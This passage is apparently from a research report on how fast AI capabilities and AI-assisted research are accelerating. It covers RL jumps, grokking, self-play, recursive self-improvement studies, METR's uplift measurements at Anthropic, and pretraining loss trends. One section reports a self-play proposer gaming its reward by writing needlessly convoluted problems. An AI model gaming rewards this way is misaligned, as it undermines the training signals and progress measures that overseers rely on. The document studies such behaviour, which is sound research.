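Thresholds could matter more when combined with RL. A slightly better base model might solve a task once in 100 attempts instead of never, and RLVR could then raise that rate quickly. Du and colleagues didn't test this, but the possibility is a reason to look for new jumps whenever a developer starts RL on a better base model.

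### Grokking

Grokking is a delayed form of learning that researchers first saw in small networks trained on tasks such as modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the network first memorises its training examples, then does badly on new ones for a long time before it learns a rule that works for both. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) lists later cases in other tasks, including versions of image classification.

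A common explanation of grokking is that the network first fits its examples without changing its internal representations much, then slowly reorganises them. If so, the network keeps learning during the plateau even though its test score doesn't show it. Researchers disagree about whether grokking is a true phase transition, like water freezing. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) cites a competing view that it is more like the slow relaxation of glass. The answer would help with forecasting, because a true phase transition becomes sharper as the system grows.

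Classic grokking is a poor model of frontier pretraining because it starts after a network has memorised its training set, whereas Du and colleagues note that language models usually underfit theirs. Sun and colleagues also use the word for their RL results, but their model was failing at the training problems rather than memorising them, because it rarely found a solution to learn from. The curves look similar, but a developer could shorten an RL plateau by adding suitable easier tasks, which wouldn't necessarily help with classic grokking.

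### Two fast training runs

DeepSeek-R1-Zero provides one of the most detailed public records of a large RLVR run. DeepSeek trained its V3 base model by RL alone, without first showing it worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives its score on the AIME 2024 competition as 15.6% at the start and 77.9% at the end, well above the average human competitor. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives a final score of 71.0%, which comes from the first version of DeepSeek's paper.)

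The run had 10,400 steps and took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs. That counts as a jump, because a company that tested only before and after the run would have seen the score rise fivefold in just over eight days.

The run also had a sharper jump after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. Both the score and the length of the model's answers rose abruptly as a result. DeepSeek's staff knew when to look for this gain, the most sudden in the run, because they had made the change that caused it.

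On a separate set of mathematics problems, the model quickly reached 90–95% on the three easiest levels, while its score on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90% over the run. Words associated with checking one's work became five to seven times as common, mostly gradually, but the word "wait" was nearly absent early on and became much more frequent after step 8,000. A behaviour can appear suddenly while the overall score rises more steadily, though the higher length limit may have contributed to the sudden increase in "wait".

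DeepMind's AlphaZero learned even faster. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it only the rules of a game and had it play against itself, starting from random moves (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

| Game | Program that AlphaZero overtook | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | Elmo | less than 2 hours |
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours |
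| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours |

These times depended on a huge number of games. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate them, and *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) puts the number of chess games in the first four hours at about 20 million. That is about 1,400 games a second, or an average of one game per chip every 3.6 seconds.

Games also avoid the problem of missing rewards. When AlphaZero plays itself, every game that isn't drawn has a winner and a loser, so it can learn from the result however weak it is. Its opponent improves at the same pace, which keeps the difficulty suitable, and the rules determine every result exactly.

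AlphaZero is therefore a reasonable guide to work that a computer can check quickly, such as formal mathematics and some programming. It shows that an RL run can pass human level in hours. But it is a poor guide to general ability, because DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, so the one that mastered chess couldn't play Go. Most work also has no exact simulator. An AI research experiment that takes 100 GPU-hours uses about 100,000 times as much chip time as one of AlphaZero's chess games, ignoring differences between the chips.

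### Models that write their own training tasks

Language models have no natural opponent to practise against, so some researchers have models write their own problems. If a model could keep producing problems of the right difficulty, it might avoid both plateaus and data shortages.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model both propose and solve small programming tasks, using a computer to run the programs and check the answers. The proposer receives this reward:

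reward = 1 − solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails

The proposer gets a reward of 0.875 for a task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, and zero for an impossible one. It therefore learns to write tasks that the solver can only just do.

A 7-billion-parameter coding model improved from 23.9% to 39.1% on average across six mathematics benchmarks after practising only on code tasks, none of them written by people. Its average on coding benchmarks rose by 5 points. Models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall. The smallest seemed to level off within about 200 steps on tasks like those in training, while the other two kept improving. All three had already learned from human text in pretraining.

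Other loops have levelled off. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) describes one that improved mostly in the first three of six rounds. In *Tool-R0* (2026), which trained models to use software tools, smaller models levelled off sooner, but a 3-billion-parameter model was still improving after five rounds.

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found one reason these loops stall. During long runs, the part of the system that writes problems learns to earn its reward by writing needlessly complicated ones that teach the solver little. In their experiments on formal mathematics, more than 80% of the problems eventually had a convoluted either-or conclusion. They added a third role, a guide that scores each new problem for clarity and for relevance to problems the solver hasn't yet solved.

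With the guide, a 7-billion-parameter model solved more of about 3,300 target problems after 200 rounds than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each. The comparison favours the small model because it trained on those problems and attempted each one eight times per round. The guide removed one cause of a plateau but did not make progress accelerate. The small model's progress still best fit an S-shaped curve, with a ceiling 7% higher than that of ordinary RL.

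### Models that revise their own training

In a more ambitious loop, a system can change how it learns. *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave an AI system access to its own model and its harness, the software that manages its prompts and tools. The system could collect data, train the model or rewrite the harness, and each new version ran the next round. The team started with Qwen3.8-27B and allowed up to ten three-hour rounds.

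| Goal given to the system | Science questions | Mathematics | Computer tasks | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scores | 65.2% | 53.3% | 12.4% | 82.0% |
| No specific goal | 73.2% | 56.7% | 9.0% | 77.2% |
| Better reasoning | 69.2% | 53.3% | 6.7% | 80.0% |
| Better use of tools | 70.2% | 70.0% | 14.6% | 80.0% |
| Better knowledge | 53.0% | 66.7% | 5.6% | 88.0% |

Every run improved at least one score, but none improved all four. In the knowledge run, the score on factual questions rose from 82% to 85% and then to 88%, while the score on science questions fell by 12 points. Two equal gains of 3 points suggest continued progress rather than acceleration. Some of the differences are also small. The mathematics test has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

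To show that a loop accelerates, researchers have to test the improvement process itself. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a swap test, in which researchers give an earlier and a later version of the improver the same starting system and the same budget. If the later version produces the better result, it has become better at making improvements. To show that the gains compound, researchers would have to find a growing advantage over repeated swap tests.

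Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 22% tested two or more repeated runs of the whole loop, so many of the reported gains could be partly due to luck. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, only four ran a swap test comparing the earlier and later versions with equal budgets. The later version did better in three (in MetaRSI, for example, the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one 7.2), and the fourth had mixed results.

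MetaRSI's result is evidence of a system getting better at improving another system, but a single comparison can't show that such gains keep growing. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a September 2026 survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues, similarly concluded that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they make later ones, but that no study has established reliable acceleration. The lack of such a finding is only weak evidence against acceleration, because few studies have looked for it properly and public experiments are much smaller than what a leading laboratory could run.

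### One task or many

A jump on one task matters for safety if that task is dangerous in itself, such as finding a serious software vulnerability. A takeoff requires much broader gains, including in the parts of AI research that a program can't check.

Sun and colleagues tested how far a sudden gain in training carries over to new problems. They trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, and around step 200 its success rate on the training problems jumped to about 70%. The table shows the model's results on new problems after the jump.

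| New problems | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| Same difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| Slightly harder | 50–75% |
| Moderately harder | 15–50% |
| Much harder | below 10% |
| New combinations of trained skills | 60–70% |
| Situations that need a different kind of solution | near zero |

The success on new combinations matters most for takeoff risk, because the model had almost never solved those problems before training. Learning a few components could let a model do many tasks that use them together. But the model made almost no progress on problems that needed a new idea, even in the same small field.

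Sudden gains on separate tasks also tend to produce a smooth rise in the average score. Suppose a test has 500 tasks, and on each one the model goes from never succeeding to always succeeding within 20 steps. If these jumps are spread evenly over 10,000 steps, the average score rises by one percentage point every 100 steps. A broad jump requires many tasks to improve at the same time, which is most likely if the same obstacle was holding them all back.

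The length limit in DeepSeek's run was an obstacle of this kind, and the harness can be another. In the tool-use run by Qu and colleagues, changes to the harness alone raised the mathematics score by 17 points and the science score by 5, without further training. A better base model could also succeed on many more tasks often enough for RL to start learning from them.

Before a run begins, a developer can check whether the same obstacle blocks many tasks. It can have the model attempt each important task many times, list the tasks with success rates near zero, and examine why the attempts fail. If the model solves a task 0.1% of the time, it needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success. That many attempts is practical for short problems but not for projects lasting several days, which the developer would have to break into stages and score separately. Sudden gains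 will probably come one task at a time if the failures have unrelated causes. But if most failures happen because the model loses track of long projects, for example, a single improvement in memory could enable the model to do many new tasks at once, including much of the work of an AI researcher.

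## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

An assessor can try to measure how much today's AI already speeds up research, as well as modelling full automation. Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' useful work. AI-driven acceleration is the factor by which AI speeds up overall capability progress, and it is usually much smaller because progress also depends on computing power. Suppose labour and computing power matter equally to research, and better software and growing training compute each account for half of a company's progress. A fourfold labour uplift then doubles the pace of software progress but makes overall progress only 1.5 times as fast.

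Timed experiments, surveys and counts of code all concern labour uplift. Capability trends show the overall pace of progress, but not how much of it AI caused.

### Timed experiments

The most direct test is to have people list the tasks they plan to do, randomly choose which ones they may do with AI, and compare how long the tasks take. METR ran such a trial with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, notes that the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

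That slowdown is a poor guide to AI research in late 2026. The models were much weaker then, and Kwa attributes part of the developers' misjudgement to inexperience with AI tools, which wouldn't apply to Anthropic's staff. The trial still shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR (2026) announced that the results were unreliable.

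| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Original developers in the second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers in the second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

By then, many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

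This can badly distort the result. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 80% on the other half, for an average saving of 45%. If the developer submits all the tasks of the first kind but only one in five of the second, the measured saving will be 22%. METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound for these developers. It is looking at other designs, such as short, intensive experiments with higher pay, or trials in which each person works either with AI or without it throughout.

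A trial of this kind also misses work that nobody would have started without AI, because it compares times only on tasks that people would have done anyway. An Anthropic researcher later told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try many more ideas.

### Surveys

Surveys can cover all of a person's work, but they rely on people's ability to judge what they would have achieved without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who estimated at the median that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the measure, and 3 times as fast. METR expects changes in speed to overstate changes in value. For example, building a dashboard in ten minutes instead of a day adds little value if nobody needed the dashboard.

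Respondents retrospectively estimated the increase in value at 1.3-fold in March 2025 and 2-fold in March 2026, and expected it to reach 2.5-fold by March 2027. The March 2025 estimate falls in the period when METR's trial measured a slowdown. Both results could be right because the two groups did different work, but the trial's participants had also reported a gain that their measured times didn't show. METR cites its own staff's low estimates as one reason to doubt the size of the reported gains.

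Anthropic staff have reported much larger gains. An earlier Anthropic report on a new model, discussed by the LessWrong commenter wunan, gave a median uplift of 2-fold and a mean above 3-fold among heavy users. The median in a March 2026 survey was 4-fold. By October, staff reported an average uplift of about 12-fold from the most capable internal model.

The increase is more informative than the levels, but only if the company asks similar people the same question each time. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, and METR also criticised the framing and coarseness of the questions.

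Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests making such answers more precise by asking whether Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI assistance if every technical employee instead worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood Research considered an uplift of that size very unlikely. A survey with this wording would at least measure the quantity that matters for the pace of research.

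### Code output

Counting code is a way to measure the speedup without relying on self-reports. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code a day into its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per person had been roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

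Kwa worked out what the figure would imply for researchers if each new line were as useful as an old one. Let M be the growth in code output and s the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If AI doesn't help with anything else, a simple economic model gives

labour uplift = M^s

When M is 8 and s is 0.5, the uplift is 2.8-fold. The uplift depends surprisingly little on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here describes how well extra coding can make up for a shortage of other work.

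| σ | Speed-up in coding per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83-fold |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91-fold |

If coding is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less of the day on it when AI makes it faster. To produce eight times as much code, they would then need AI to have sped up coding more than eightfold, which would also free a lot of time for other work. If coding is a good substitute, they spend most of the day on it, and a smaller speed-up explains the same output.

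The choice of s matters much more. Kwa set it at 0.5 because that was roughly the median value that the people he asked found reasonable. The uplift would be 1.9-fold if s were 0.3 and 4.3-fold if it were 0.7. Anthropic could measure this share from its own records.

The average line of code may also be less useful than before. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3-fold and 2.7-fold. AI can also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added 1.2 to 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Correcting for a value near the middle of that range lowers the uplift to about 2-fold. Some of the new code has little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other.

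He doubts that wordy code explains most of the increase, because AI already wrote most of the code in the last quarter of 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Output per person then rose to 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that. His central estimate is that coding agents alone provide an uplift of about 2.5 times, although some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

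Even the 2.8-fold labour uplift would speed up the company's research and development only about 1.8-fold. This estimate comes from Kwa, who uses a rule of thumb from AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and raises the labour uplift to the power 0.55. In April 2026, Anthropic said that AI's contribution was well short of doubling its pace of progress.

### Public research records

Contests with public records let outsiders measure progress directly, because anyone can rerun the winning code. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which the researcher Keller Jordan started in 2024, entrants race to train a small language model to a fixed pretraining loss on eight chips. The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to about 3 minutes in January 2025.

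That is a 15-fold gain in about eight months, before AI agents could do much of the work. So rapid improvement in such a contest is not evidence that AI is accelerating research. A slowdown wouldn't show that AI is useless either, because entrants find the easiest improvements first. The pace also depends on how many people take part.

Each speedrun experiment also takes minutes, so computing power hardly limits the contest, and the same labour uplift should speed it up more than it would frontier research. Some of the improvements may not work in larger models. The contest would be more useful as a fixed test, in which an assessor gives each new AI model the same early record, number of chips and number of days, then compares how much time each one takes off that record. That would show whether AI is getting better at this kind of research, but not how much it speeds up a laboratory.

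### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside examination of a leading developer so far. METR wanted to learn whether Anthropic's capability growth had accelerated and how much of the acceleration came from AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, was at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and interviewed about 15 employees.

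Anthropic also gave them internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to those models.

METR controlled the conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information without METR's agreement. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers accelerate. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

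METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR noted that criticising the redactions might affect its future access to companies. Readers have to take much of the argument on trust, though none of this suggests that the findings are wrong.

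Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal capability index, AECI, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) reads the older trend as about 15 points a year and the newer one as about 29.

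That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR changed its assumptions, for example about how difficulty varies across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. This wider range better reflects what the public data can establish.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

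METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers disagree about AI's share, and much of the evidence behind METR's figure is redacted.

The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not of all Anthropic's progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the additional 0.9. AI alone would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, and other changes alone about 1.2 times as fast. So even if the overall pace has doubled, AI alone may not have doubled it.

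METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private estimates. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, but less than twofold. A private version gave a central estimate just below twofold and called a higher value plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story, quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

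AECI covers tasks with clear answers, and AI may be improving more slowly at messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths inferred from ECI scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the lengths inferred from ECI were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolation from benchmarks predicted.

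This is a serious reason not to treat AECI as a measure of research ability. But Naam had almost no data from Anthropic, and companies may count success on internal work differently from METR. The comparison is also compatible with the finding that benchmark progress has accelerated, though it weakens the case for inferring that everything else has sped up too.

Better benchmarks may not settle the matter soon. Anthropic's tests are increasingly saturated. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Cotra and Denain didn't rely on such tests when they measured the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss.

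### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

If AI has doubled a company's overall progress, it must have raised its researchers' productivity by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimated how much more. The calculation by Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, has four steps:

1. **AI has roughly doubled the overall pace.** Cotra starts from METR's central conclusion.
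2. **Training compute is growing no faster than before.** Better software must therefore supply all the extra progress. If software and compute each supplied half of earlier progress, software must now improve three times as fast. If software supplied two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.
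3. **Labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and AI adds only labour.** In the model she uses, which corresponds to ρ = 0 in the CES formula, research output grows with the square root of labour. A two- to threefold speed-up then needs a four- to ninefold labour uplift.
4. **Ideas become harder to find.** Several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier improvements, so sustaining the pace takes still more labour. Cotra suggests that the uplift is now perhaps tenfold.

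She describes a tenfold uplift as giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day. This would speed up research more than having ten times as many researchers, because large teams duplicate work and have to coordinate.

The result depends heavily on the measured pace. The table shows the results of repeating steps 2 and 3 with METR's different estimates, assuming that AI caused 80% of the acceleration and that software and compute each accounted for half of earlier progress.

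| Overall pace, compared with before October 2025 | AI-driven acceleration | Speed-up in software progress | Labour uplift, before step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.2 | 1.3-fold |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.6 | 2.7-fold |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 2.4 | 6-fold |
| 2.9 | 2.52 | 4.0 | 16-fold |

METR's alternative assumptions are thus enough to raise the estimated uplift from hardly any to more than Cotra suggests. A compute bottleneck would raise the estimate further. In the row for a pace of 1.9, the labour uplift would have to be 7-fold if ρ were −0.2 and 13-fold if ρ were −0.5.

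Step 4 depends on how long AI has been driving the acceleration. Suppose software efficiency used to triple every year and AI has doubled that pace for four months. Software is then about 1.4 times as efficient as it would have been without AI. If r, the returns to research, is 1 and researchers don't duplicate each other's work, research output must be another 1.4 times higher to keep up the new pace. Because output grows with the square root of labour, this doubles the labour required, and a fourfold uplift becomes about eightfold. If AI had doubled the pace for a full year, the uplift would be 36-fold. METR's view that other factors were important in late 2025 favours the shorter period, but nobody outside Anthropic has the data to date AI's contribution precisely.

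Cotra points out that her estimate is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but that figure supports her estimate less than it appears to. It is an average from informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji, and METR treats it as very loose evidence. The employees were also judging how much faster they did their own work, which may overstate the gain in its value. In METR's survey of technical workers, the reported gain in speed was 1.5 to 2 times the gain in value. Adjusting the twelvefold figure by the same ratio would give a sixfold to eightfold gain in value, which would still be large.

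By Kwa's method, if coding and other work each took half of researchers' time, a tenfold uplift through coding alone would require 100 times as much useful code. Even if Anthropic's code output had doubled again since the second quarter, to 16 times the old level, AI would also have to make other work, such as planning, reading and discussion, about six times as fast. An uplift well above Kwa's 2.5-fold by October is plausible, because the models had improved and they help with more than code. But a tenfold uplift would mean that AI had greatly sped up nearly all of a researcher's work, which can't be determined from code output.

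### Rival explanations

Even if METR is right that progress accelerated, it could be wrong about the cause. METR examined Anthropic's training compute and was confident that faster growth in it, the simplest alternative explanation, did not cause the acceleration. Outsiders can't check the figures, but METR saw them, so its conclusion deserves considerable weight. That conclusion doesn't rule out other changes in how Anthropic uses its chips, such as moving a larger share to reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster.

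Hiring is harder to dismiss as a cause. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's assessment, dprkay counted two who mentioned it. One called it probably the biggest factor, and the other ranked it among the top two. Hiring at the usual rate is already part of the earlier trend, so only unusually fast hiring could cause an acceleration. If Anthropic had twice as many researchers as that trend implied, then under Cotra's assumptions software progress would be 1.4 times as fast and overall progress 1.2 times as fast. Hiring could therefore explain much of an acceleration to 1.3 or 1.4 times the earlier pace, but Anthropic would need nine times the expected number of researchers to double the pace through hiring alone.

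Another quoted researcher favoured an explanation that is redacted in the assessment and identified only as a factor unrelated to AI.

The acceleration may also look large because Anthropic was progressing unusually slowly before it, a possibility METR acknowledges. A specific version of this explanation is nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic got its gains from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. If AI assistance had doubled the pace of progress a second time, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024.

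This is a good argument against combining the two accelerations into one steepening curve. It is less convincing as a full explanation of Anthropic's recent pace, because METR had internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Both explanations could be partly true. Delayed gains from reinforcement learning may have started the acceleration in late 2025, and AI assistance may be sustaining it.

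The remaining possibility is that a single model caused a one-time jump in scores. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic began using internally in early 2026, belongs to a family of larger models than the Opus series and scored far above its predecessors. If scores kept rising by 15 points a year and one new model added another 14 points at once, the total for that year would be 29 points. A straight line fitted to the scores would then make the pace appear to have doubled, although the underlying pace hadn't changed.

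Mowshowitz (2026) accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a one-time jump at Mythos could explain the public models' scores. The unreleased models make that explanation less plausible because they continue the steeper trend. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

dprkay tested a compromise by using Claude to redraw METR's graph. With a jump at Mythos and a change of slope at the same point, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. When the change of slope came ten weeks after early access to Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to make use of the model, it was 1.69 times. A jump therefore removes about a quarter to a third of the extra pace, and most of the acceleration remains. These fits use few models with wide error bars, so they can't establish whether there was a jump, only that one wouldn't explain everything.

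If earlier Claude models helped Anthropic develop Mythos, AI caused some of the jump. Training compute could also have contributed, even if its overall growth didn't speed up. dprkay suggests that Mythos may have been on Anthropic's usual compute trend, while the Opus models released around the same time used less compute than the trend implied.

Scores from later models can distinguish between these explanations. If the gain was a single step, progress should return to about 15 points a year once Anthropic has several models of the same size as Mythos to compare. If it came from delayed gains from reinforcement learning, the pace should stay high but steady. If AI assistance is the main cause, the pace should keep rising as the models Anthropic uses internally improve, unless compute shortages or harder problems cancel the benefit.

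## Interpreting the recent fall in pretraining loss

Capability scores mix the effects of pretraining and RL, so they can't show which of the two has sped up. Pretraining loss depends only on the base model. OpenAI published its loss record in November 2026 and Anthropic followed in December. Both records suggest that base models improved faster in 2026 than before, but they don't show why.

### A worked example of log-perplexity

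OpenAI reports loss as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this measure uses natural logarithms, whereas the formula given earlier uses base 2. Dividing OpenAI's figures by 0.693 converts them to bits.

Suppose two models predict a line of code that calculates an average.

| Next token | Model A's probability | Model A's loss | Model B's probability | Model B's loss |
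|---|---|---|---|---|
| return | 90% | 0.11 | 95% | 0.05 |
| total | 50% | 0.69 | 60% | 0.51 |
| / | 25% | 1.39 | 40% | 0.92 |
| count | 10% | 2.30 | 20% | 1.61 |
| Average | | 1.12 | | 0.77 |

Raising e to the power of the average loss gives the perplexity, which is 3.1 for model A and 2.2 for model B. Model A was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about three equally likely tokens each time. More than 80% of model B's advantage comes from the last two tokens, which were the hardest to predict.

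### Why the gains normally shrink

The usual scaling law for pretraining comes from Hoffmann and colleagues. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the study led by Ho that produced the threefold-a-year estimate, takes it as a starting point:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. It is above zero because some text is unpredictable. For example, no model can predict with certainty what a programmer will name a variable.

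When a developer multiplies its compute by the same factor every year, the law predicts smaller and smaller reductions in loss. Suppose a model's loss is 0.60 above the floor E, and every tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of that gap. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.18, the second by 0.13, the third by 0.09 and the fourth by 0.06. A chart of loss against time should therefore flatten out, but OpenAI's chart gets steeper.

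### OpenAI's figures

Pachocki published the data on November 22, 2026. OpenAI had tested 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of their training data. The table combines some losses already given with others from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column gives the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token.

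| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The rates given earlier, 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 since then, come from two joined straight lines that Cotra and Denain fitted to the 13 models. They left out an unreleased internal model that also appears on OpenAI's chart. The second line is 7.1 times as steep as the first, but other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

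The early line also exaggerates how often OpenAI tried and failed to improve its base models. The chart places models by release date, and a company can release several models built on one base. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of 0.904, so they probably share a base. A flat stretch can mean that OpenAI released no better base model, even if its researchers were finding improvements throughout.

### Whether the test could create the break

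Loss per token depends on how text is split into tokens, so the notes *Perplexity of a probability distribution* warn against comparing models with different vocabularies. Suppose one model splits a file into 300 tokens and has a loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 270. A second model predicts the file just as well, with the same total loss, but splits it into only 270 tokens. Its loss is therefore 1.00 per token.

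OpenAI switched to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o, and TheZvi reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If it doesn't, the switch could have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the early line too flat. The switch couldn't have caused the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its vocabulary again.

Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. One reason is that developers now train more heavily on code, so newer models may predict code better without improving as much at anything else. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against this. Ivanov measured 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, on web text, code and miscellaneous data. Losses on the three mixtures were closely correlated, and the choice of mixture made little difference to his results.

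That makes a pure code effect less likely but doesn't rule one out for OpenAI, because the company's codebase is much narrower than Ivanov's text mixtures. If OpenAI collected the sample recently, newer models would also have an advantage because they had seen more of that period's software libraries and coding habits. Ivanov avoided this problem by using only text written after every model's training data ended.

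OpenAI acknowledges that its sample is small. But every model was tested on the same text, so an unusual sample would probably shift all the scores in a similar way rather than change the shape of the curve. A measurement effect could explain some of the sevenfold change, but there is no good evidence that it explains most of the change.

### More compute, better data and delayed work

If the improvement is real, greater scale is the simplest explanation, but probably only a partial one. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and its loss was only about 0.03 lower. At that rate, getting from GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 to 0.76 would take at least a thousand times as much compute as GPT-4.5 used. Unless GPT-4.5 was an unusually inefficient run, OpenAI must also have found better methods or data.

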